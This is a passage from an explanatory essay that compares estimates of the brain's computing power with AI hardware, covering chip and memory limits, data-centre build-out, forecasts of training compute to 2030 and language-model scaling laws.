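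The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's communication capacity to be comparable to or lower than that of an Nvidia V100 chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike arrival as one step in a standard test of how quickly computers can search a network. It estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, and the same ratio would give the brain about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects how engineers balance supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect evolution to have produced the same ratio in the brain. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

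Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21. These are his personal judgements, and his training is in philosophy. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Why a copy costs more

Estimates for brain emulation go far higher. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and 5 × 10^15 to 10^28 bits of storage. The ranges cover different levels of detail, from simple spiking neurons to individual molecules, and nobody knows which level a faithful emulation needs.

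Unlike an emulation, a program that only matches the brain's performance can use any method. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers in their head. An emulation running at 10^19 FLOP/s would use 10^20 FLOP to get the answer, while a calculator would need one multiplication. An emulation can't use such shortcuts, though some of what the brain does may not have any.

Even fairly simple emulations need a lot of computing power. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of their longer report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A mouse brain would take 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. Their more complex scenario divides each neuron into five compartments and includes brief changes in synapse strength with use. It leaves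 out glia, neuromodulators (chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons) and the lasting changes behind long-term memory, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

Much of the gap between 10^19 FLOP/s and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s comes from how often each synapse is updated. Conventional simulators update every synapse 10,000 times a second, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses and roughly 10 FLOP per update, this requires 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith counts only the moments when a spike arrives, at most about once a second. "Event-driven" simulators also compute only when something happens, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would cut the total by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller if many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

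### Simulations on supercomputers

In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). It represented each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments and took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, GeekWire (2025) reported. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, said that realistic models would need much more detailed data. The mouse model had no plasticity (lasting changes in its connections), no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input.

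The run gives a rough estimate of the computing power needed to copy a brain in detail. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for it. Running 32 times faster to keep up with a living mouse would take 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A human brain with 10^14 synapses has about 3,800 times as many as the model, so it would need proportionally more, about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^21.

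Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used much simpler neurons, each of which sums its input, leaks some of it away, and fires at a threshold. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of what its 18,432 nodes could do at full speed. The arithmetic was simple, but each spike requires access to scattered places in memory and produces small messages, averaging 357 bytes, on a network that works best with packets of several thousand bytes.

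Brain scans determined how densely the model's regions were connected, but the program drew the strengths of individual connections at random, so the model contains nobody's memories. Because those strengths never changed, the program could regenerate a connection from a random seed whenever it was needed, which reduced memory use to 22 per cent in a smaller test. An emulation of a particular person would have to store what that person had learned.

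### Do neurons compute more than the estimates assume?

The most serious objection to Carlsmith's range is that it treats neurons as simpler than they are. Most inputs to a neuron arrive on its dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body, and a stretch of dendrite can by itself respond to a combination of inputs. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers, according to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025). One layer was enough once the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond strongly only when several nearby inputs arrive together.

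Later work supports the same conclusion. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes single pyramidal neurons as general-purpose computing units that perform much worse without their dendritic structure. In August 2026, *Scientific American* reported evidence from living animals that dendrites process information independently of the cell body.

Carlsmith calculates that using a network like Beniaguev's for every neuron could bring the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron, which is 10,000 times the top of his range. But the network shows only that this much computing is enough to imitate the cell, and less may be enough. The Fugaku model would need about 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron to run in real time, so the network saves little computing compared with simulating the cell in detail. The network also reproduces everything about the cell's firing, including whatever makes no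 difference to thought.

One study of recorded neurons seems to favour the simple picture. In *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity*, Lynn (2026) found that a model that adds up only the separate contributions of a few other cells explains more than 90 per cent of the variability in mouse neurons' activity, and that five well-chosen cells were enough for the median neuron.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) uses an imaginary neuron to show that coarse measurement can hide a cell's complexity. The neuron has six inputs on two branches, and each branch responds only when all three of its inputs are active. The cell fires 6 per cent of the time when neither branch responds, 46 per cent when one does and 86 per cent when both do. For an observer who sees all six inputs, an additive model captures 55 per cent of the predictable information. For one who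 sees only a single summary at the cell body, it captures 98.9 per cent of what is still predictable.

Lynn's model also predicts each neuron's activity from what other neurons are doing at the same moment, and these need not be its inputs. If two cells are driven by a common source, the activity of one will predict the other's well, however much computing produced it. The result is therefore weak evidence for a low estimate of the computing power needed. The dendrite experiments are better evidence for a higher estimate, though they don't show how much higher.

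### Other cells and memory

Critics also point out that the synapse count ignores glia and the brain's other forms of signalling. Carlsmith accepts that these may be important but argues that modelling them would add little computation, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than ordinary spiking. For example, if 10^11 glial cells each took 1,000 FLOP/s to model, they would add 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of his central figure. This argument is weaker for undiscovered mechanisms, although most of the experts who had a view did not expect such mechanisms to do most of the brain's information processing.

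The objection about memory is harder to answer. Carlsmith assumes there is enough memory, but an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 1,250 H100s. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model would not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory.

Memory has also grown more slowly than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. Their estimates also assume that the connections between chips are fast enough.

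A program that matches the brain's performance does not have to simulate each synapse or store data for each one. But if human abilities depend on that much stored detail, matching them would require at least a room full of chips.

### Comparison with today's machines

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its Grok 4 model in 2025. That was the largest known training run at the time, and later ones have probably been larger. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as the brain does in 32 years at that rate. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the mechanistic range, the training took about 5 times as much. If it runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, the training took about 1/2,000 as much.

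The comparison is loose, because a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a language model learns from far more text than anyone could read. But unless the brain computes much more than Carlsmith thinks likely, developers give their models at least as much computation to learn with as a person gets, so a shortage of computation can't explain whatever people still do better.

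The relevant figure for running a system is speed. A data centre with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, roughly the scale of the largest sites in 2026, can perform 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching a brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which is slightly below the capacity of that one site. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one brain, the site could run 1.5 million systems as capable as a person.

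Those are peak speeds. If the chips sustained 40 per cent of their peak, the site would deliver 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s and fall short of the upper figure. At the 1 per cent that LineShine reached with its spiking neurons, it would deliver 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is still 15,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate.

The brain's advantage in energy depends on the same uncertain number. An H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

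| Computing power that matches the brain, FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | about a third |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 35 million times |

The common claim that the brain is vastly more efficient than a computer depends on which estimate is used. At Carlsmith's central figure, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip, but at the bottom of his range it is less efficient. The last row's figure of 5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule is hard to believe because it exceeds the 3 × 10^19 that Davidson and colleagues calculated as the ceiling for conventional 8-bit chips. To reach it, the brain would have to operate at the Landauer limit, or avoid erasing bits, while using warm, noisy cells.

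The brain's energy advantage is much larger when compared with training an AI model or emulating a brain. A brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in 32 years, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $560 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Training Grok 4 on H100s would take at least 3.6 × 10^14 joules, about 18,000 times as much. Emulating a brain at 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10,000 H100s drawing 7 megawatts, or 350,000 times the power a brain uses.

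### The floor, and the software above it

Existing computers probably exceed the minimum computing power needed to match a human brain. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 can do enough arithmetic, and about a thousand would also have enough memory if each synapse needs one byte. The minimum would approach the capacity of the largest data centres only under assumptions near his upper figure, such as that each neuron requires a computationally demanding network. Only the more detailed brain emulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's range clearly require more than existing computers can provide, and matching human performance does not obviously require any emulation.

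Even with enough computing power, someone would still have to work out how to write the program. The supercomputer Fugaku could already perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody knew how to make it do everything a person can do.

Training partly solves the software problem by turning computation and data into software that nobody could write by hand. This makes some of the software problem a hardware problem again. But the computation needed to find a capable program can't be estimated from the brain's speed, because it depends on the training method and the data, and a bad method could fail with any amount of hardware.

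## Measurements of chips, memory and power supply

Training capable AI takes computing power, so the pace of AI progress may depend on how quickly developers can get more of it. Much of the evidence for such a hardware bottleneck is measurable: chip costs, memory bandwidth, and the power draw and construction time of a site.

### Where faster chips come from

Manufacturers have four main ways to make a chip faster. They can shrink its transistors, so that more fit on the die and each uses less energy. They can add arithmetic units that work in parallel. They can use shorter numbers, because a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 16-bit numbers. And they can replace general-purpose circuits with specialised ones, such as the Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's chips, which multiply blocks of numbers at once.

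Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for drawing images. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give specifications for three generations of NVIDIA's GPUs, the first from 2020:

| GPU | 16-bit FLOP/s | Power, watts | FLOP per joule | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 400 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 2.0 |
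| H100 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 2.25 × 10^12 | 8 |

The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, mainly because it consists of two dies joined together. Each die is only about 14 per cent faster than an H100. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a page from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200's speed with 4-bit numbers as 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 29 times the A100's 16-bit speed. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4 and the second die for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 3.6 for smaller transistors, better circuits and higher power.

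Shortening the numbers used in computation is the source of improvement closest to its limit. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and halving its length again would leave four. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, to 3 or 4 bits each with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate results are harder to compress because a few of them are about a hundred times larger than the rest.

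Chipmakers can add dies for as long as someone will pay for the silicon and the power, but they cannot shrink transistors indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumed that a transistor cannot be smaller than about one silicon atom, and its model projects that the performance of current types of GPU will level off between 2027 and 2035.

### The memory wall

Chips can often calculate faster than memory can supply them with data, and the resulting slowdown is called the memory wall. It matters most when a language model generates text, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token.

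Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a B200 for a single user. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the chip performs 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits:

- moving the data: 10^11 bytes ÷ 8 × 10^12 bytes per second = 12.5 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 2 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 0.04 milliseconds

The user gets at most 80 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are busy for about a third of one per cent of the time. An infinitely fast processor would hardly help. Engineers summarise this with the roofline model:

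attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory speed × FLOP per byte fetched)

The remedy is batching, which does more arithmetic with each byte. The chip serves many users at once, fetching each parameter once and applying it to everyone's next token. With about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching, and the chip would produce about 22,000 tokens a second.

In practice the chip runs out of memory first. A language model keeps intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, in a store called the key-value cache, and each user needs a separate one. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, takes 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens of text and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000. A B200 has 192 gigabytes. If the example model had the same cache, 92 gigabytes would be left for users once the parameters were loaded:

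| Users at once | Text held for each user | Data fetched per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 |
| 70 | 4,000 tokens | 191 GB | 24 ms | 2,900 |
| 2 | 128,000 tokens | 186 GB | 23 ms | 86 |

Batching raises output about 37-fold for short texts but barely raises it for long ones. Even with 70 users, the arithmetic circuits are busy only 13 per cent of the time. Eight chips sharing one copy of the parameters would have room for about 1,100 users with short texts. This would double the output per chip if the links between the chips were fast enough and 1,100 people used the model at once.

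Software has eased the memory limit considerably. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed 19.3 gigabytes of cache for the same 4,000 tokens, about 15 times as much as Llama 3 70B, because its designers had not yet learned to let parts of the model share cached results. In another method, speculative decoding, a small model generates several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so fetching the large model's parameters once can yield several tokens.

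Reading a prompt and training a model differ from writing a reply because the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The memory wall therefore mainly affects the cost and speed of running a model.

Fetching data also takes more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process, in which fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation took a few (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). Ho and colleagues give more recent rates of 5 picojoules per bit fetched and 0.15 per operation. At those rates, each token in the single-user example takes 4 joules for fetching and 0.03 for arithmetic. When 70 users share each fetch of the parameters, fetching takes about 0.11 joules per token, still more than three times as much as the arithmetic.

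### Have GPUs stopped improving?

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had developed widely used methods for shortening the numbers in models, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. His argument about hardware has several steps:

1. Useful computation means bringing distant information together and then combining it. Smaller transistors make the combining cheap but do much less for the movement, because the cost of movement rises steeply with distance. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip.
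2. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as Tensor Cores, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Those are now used up, and what remains is trade-offs.
3. Each equal step of improvement in AI needs a multiple of the resources of the last one. Exponentially better GPUs used to cancel this out, so costs rose only steadily. Now costs must rise exponentially too.
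4. This leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further growth becomes physically infeasible.

He thought better ways of connecting chips within a rack or data centre still mattered, but expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, which sells AI computing services, replied a week later. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of the FLOP their chips could perform, and that running a model often uses less than 10 per cent. He also argues that published models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs had barely come into use.

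Fu's 20 per cent figure may be too low. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, a post by Baobao Algorithm Notes, calculated about 37 per cent for one of the models he named. Even if Fu is right, perfect use of the chips would yield a factor of 5, and training compute has been growing by that much each year. Training with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones might double the gain. Together, these improvements would provide roughly the order of magnitude Fu promises, but developers can make them only once.

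The low figure for running models is weaker support for Fu because it is expected from the memory wall, as the 13 per cent in the example shows. Better programming alone will therefore not recover most of the shortfall. His point about lag seems stronger. Hardware designers may have finished adding short number formats while developers have only begun to train with them, so models could keep improving for some time after chips stop improving.

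Price data settle the claim about 2018 fairly clearly. Epoch AI divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that only halves the length and doubles the rate shows no gain. This excludes much of the gain that Dettmers would attribute to one-off features. Performance per dollar grew 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then about 100 per cent a year, as buyers moved to the generation that includes the B200.

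NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Some of that gain came before 2018, but the GB300 also delivers 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020. That is an increase of about 30 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

Dettmers's case is stronger if the measure is data movement. At Patel and Singh's street prices, memory speed per dollar rose by only about 40 per cent between the A100 and the B200, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar rose 2.6-fold. These prices are rough enough that the true memory gain could be anywhere from zero to a doubling. However, whole systems have improved faster than their arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI built an index of how well hardware runs models, which takes account of memory and the links between chips. Using this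 index, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, depend heavily on memory because they accumulate a great deal of text.

The third step of Dettmers's argument gets the history wrong, though correcting it partly supports his conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. More compute per dollar explains only the difference between the two rates. Costs were already rising exponentially in the years when, by Dettmers's account, better GPUs were holding them down. Developers have scaled mostly by spending more, and they can't multiply their spending by 3.5 every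 year for long.

New computing capacity is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing but considers them statistically insignificant, and they may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers train models for longer or devote a larger share of their chips to one model, but eventually its growth has to slow to the pace of supply.

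One of the "one, maybe two" years Dettmers gave has passed, and the build-out continues. In autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction, forecast 50 gigawatts of additions in 2027, and called that year's construction "largely locked in". Capacity will probably still be growing when his deadline passes.

In January 2026 the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), and their views converged somewhat, according to the episode notes. Both thought AI agents were already very useful and that much of AI's effect would depend on how widely people used it.

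### What limits the building of more

The scarcest input has changed several times since 2024. AI chips combine three main components. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory dies on top of one another to deliver data quickly. Advanced packaging is the process that mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring.

Of the three AI chip components, packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of the packaging, then expanded its capacity, and memory became the main shortage. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and all of them had effectively sold out. Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production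 lines at SK Hynix, one of the HBM makers.

AI chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic. Products such as phones used most of the advanced logic. Getting more dies by outbidding is becoming harder as more AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and SemiAnalysis considers the shortage of capacity on that process one of the main constraints in 2026.

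The memory shortage and the memory wall have a common cause. Designers respond to the wall by adding memory, so NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 80 in the H100. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

Chip makers could expand their factories faster if they were willing to take the risk. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that NVIDIA's earnings in 2025 alone would have paid for everything TSMC invested over the previous three years. Chip makers have been more cautious than their customers, probably because a factory takes years to pay for itself and demand might not last.

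Electric power has been less of an obstacle than many people expected. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power is a small part of the total cost, so developers can afford to pay well above the usual price for it. At the prices given by Ho and colleagues, five years of electricity for an H100 costs a tenth as much as the chip. Hardware is also becoming more efficient. The largest computing capacity at any single site has doubled every seven months and the largest power capacity every ten months, which implies that computing per watt rises by about 43 per cent a year.

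Local politics may matter more than the supply of electricity. SemiAnalysis named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the largest risk to American data centre construction in 2028. But it rejected press reports that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the American data centres due in 2026. In six months, it had changed its year-end forecast by about 1 per cent for sites that the largest companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for rented space.

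A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Decisions made in late 2026 will therefore do little to raise or lower capacity before 2029.

Money is the limit that tightens most predictably. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more of it each year, spending on chips grows about 68 per cent a year, or about eightfold in four years. Investment in computing infrastructure was already 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An eightfold rise would bring it to about 11 per cent, or less if the economy grew in the meantime. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

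Lenders and investors were still willing to fund AI computing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and that its spending was growing 4-fold a year. Epoch's study of Anthropic's plans concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) describes SpaceX's plan to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in one year, at about $50 billion per gigawatt.

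### The forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest possible training run under each of several limits:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many American sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
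| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached.

The limit in the last row arises because training updates must happen in sequence. The chips pass a batch of examples through the model's layers in order, work backwards through them to find out how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. The next batch can't start until that is done. Adding chips lets developers process more examples in each batch, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples barely improve the update. A larger training run then needs more updates in sequence, and because each takes a minimum amount of time, the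 run eventually can't finish in the months available. This limit is at least 15 times higher than the forecast.

Training compute appears to have kept up with the forecast, though developers disclose little. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The forecast requires a run 400 times larger. Counting from mid-2025, training compute would reach that level in early 2029 if it grew 5-fold a year, in late 2029 at 4-fold, and around the start of 2032 at 2.5-fold, the rate at which new capacity is growing.

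Data centre capacity provides a second check on the growth of training runs. The largest site in August 2024 had the capacity of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the largest in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's. That is slightly more than the largest run would use at the end of 2026 if training compute grew 4-fold a year from Grok 4.

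A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 19 million H100-equivalents running for 300 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is 13 times the capacity of Colossus 2 and slightly more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) counted worldwide. Meta's Hyperion, the next very large site with a published date, should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be slower growth than the recent doubling every seven months. If single sites kept growing at Hyperion's pace, one would reach 19 million in early 2030. Training across several sites could make such a run possible sooner.

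The power requirement has become easier to meet. Epoch expected such a run to need 6 gigawatts. At the 8-bit efficiency NVIDIA specifies for its Vera Rubin sites, the same computing capacity would draw about 3 gigawatts. Building it would cost about $150 billion, at $50 billion per gigawatt. The forecast still looks achievable by 2030, and achieving it now depends more on memory supply and willingness to spend than on the power shortage that Epoch ranked first.

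### Other kinds of chip

Claims of tenfold or thousandfold gains are common for new chip designs, but even ordinary chips fall well short of their specifications. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. An independent test that Patel and Singh cite measured about 6.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This was less than an H100 achieved, because AMD's software was less mature.

Digital chips from other designers have the firmest results among the alternatives. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. Some of that advantage arises because Epoch uses Google's own cost for the TPU but the market price, which includes profit, for NVIDIA's chip.

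A more radical group of digital chips keeps the whole model in SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the processor. A Groq chip reads its SRAM at 80 terabytes per second, ten times the speed of a B200's memory, but holds only 230 megabytes. Serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of these chips in nine racks. They produce about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 terabytes per second. Three wafers could hold the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and read all of it in a few millionths of a second, so memory would no longer limit the model's speed. Customers are paying for this speed. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of Cerebras capacity. The measured gain is mostly in how fast each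 user gets an answer, and these chips need far more silicon to hold the same model.

Chips that calculate inside or next to the memory would save time and energy because the data would hardly have to travel. Patel and Singh consider this the most promising near-term response to the memory wall. Qualcomm projects that its AI250, due in 2027, will use this method to achieve more than ten times the effective memory speed.

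Analog chips take the idea further by doing the multiplication where each parameter is stored. They store the parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The results are noisy, though, and converting them to digital form takes energy. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons by exchanging spikes and staying idle in between, and photonic chips calculate with light. Patel and Singh judge that neither design is ready for use with the largest models.

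Researchers calculated the biggest projected gain, a 50-million-fold energy saving, for a thermodynamic computer recognising a handwritten digit. A 100-billion-parameter model needs almost 4 million times as many multiply-and-add steps for each token as recognising the digit takes.

A chip could also have one model's parameters wired permanently into its circuits, so it would never need to fetch them from memory. The size is plausible. At 4 bits each, 100 billion parameters come to 4 × 10^11 bits, and a B200 has 2.08 × 10^11 transistors, so at one transistor per bit the parameters would fill about two B200s before any arithmetic circuits were added. The key-value cache would still need ordinary memory, because it changes with every token. Timing is the larger difficulty. Logic dies leave the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and design adds more time, so each chip would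 arrive with a model at least several months old and could never run a newer one. That might suit a cheap, stable service that many people use, but developers who replace their best model every few months would gain little from it.

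## Statistical studies of how much progress depends on hardware

A shortage of chips can hold AI back only to the extent that progress depends on chips. Researchers measure that dependence by comparing how well different models perform with how much computation went into them. The comparison is fairly precise when the training method stays the same, but much less so across the history of the field, because methods, staff and budgets have changed along with the chips.

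### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. For a language model, the error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

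loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Under this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, whatever the size of the starting model. Each further 11 per cent reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens of text, they found

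loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer divides this compute well between a larger model and more text, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.69. Halving that excess takes about 90 times the compute, an increase that would take a little under three years at the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year.

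The paper also gives an example of software replacing hardware. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had four times as many parameters and learned from only 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with the right balance of size and text could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute.

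### Compute at run time

Both formulas describe only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They don't predict which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do, and they treat its ability as fixed once training ends. Ability isn't fixed at that point in reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the models learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before replying. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer.

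Developers could now improve results in three ways, all of which use chips, but run-time compute also has diminishing returns. In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved 75.7 per cent of a set of visual puzzles at one setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation (Chollet 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). The extra computation roughly halved the number of failures.

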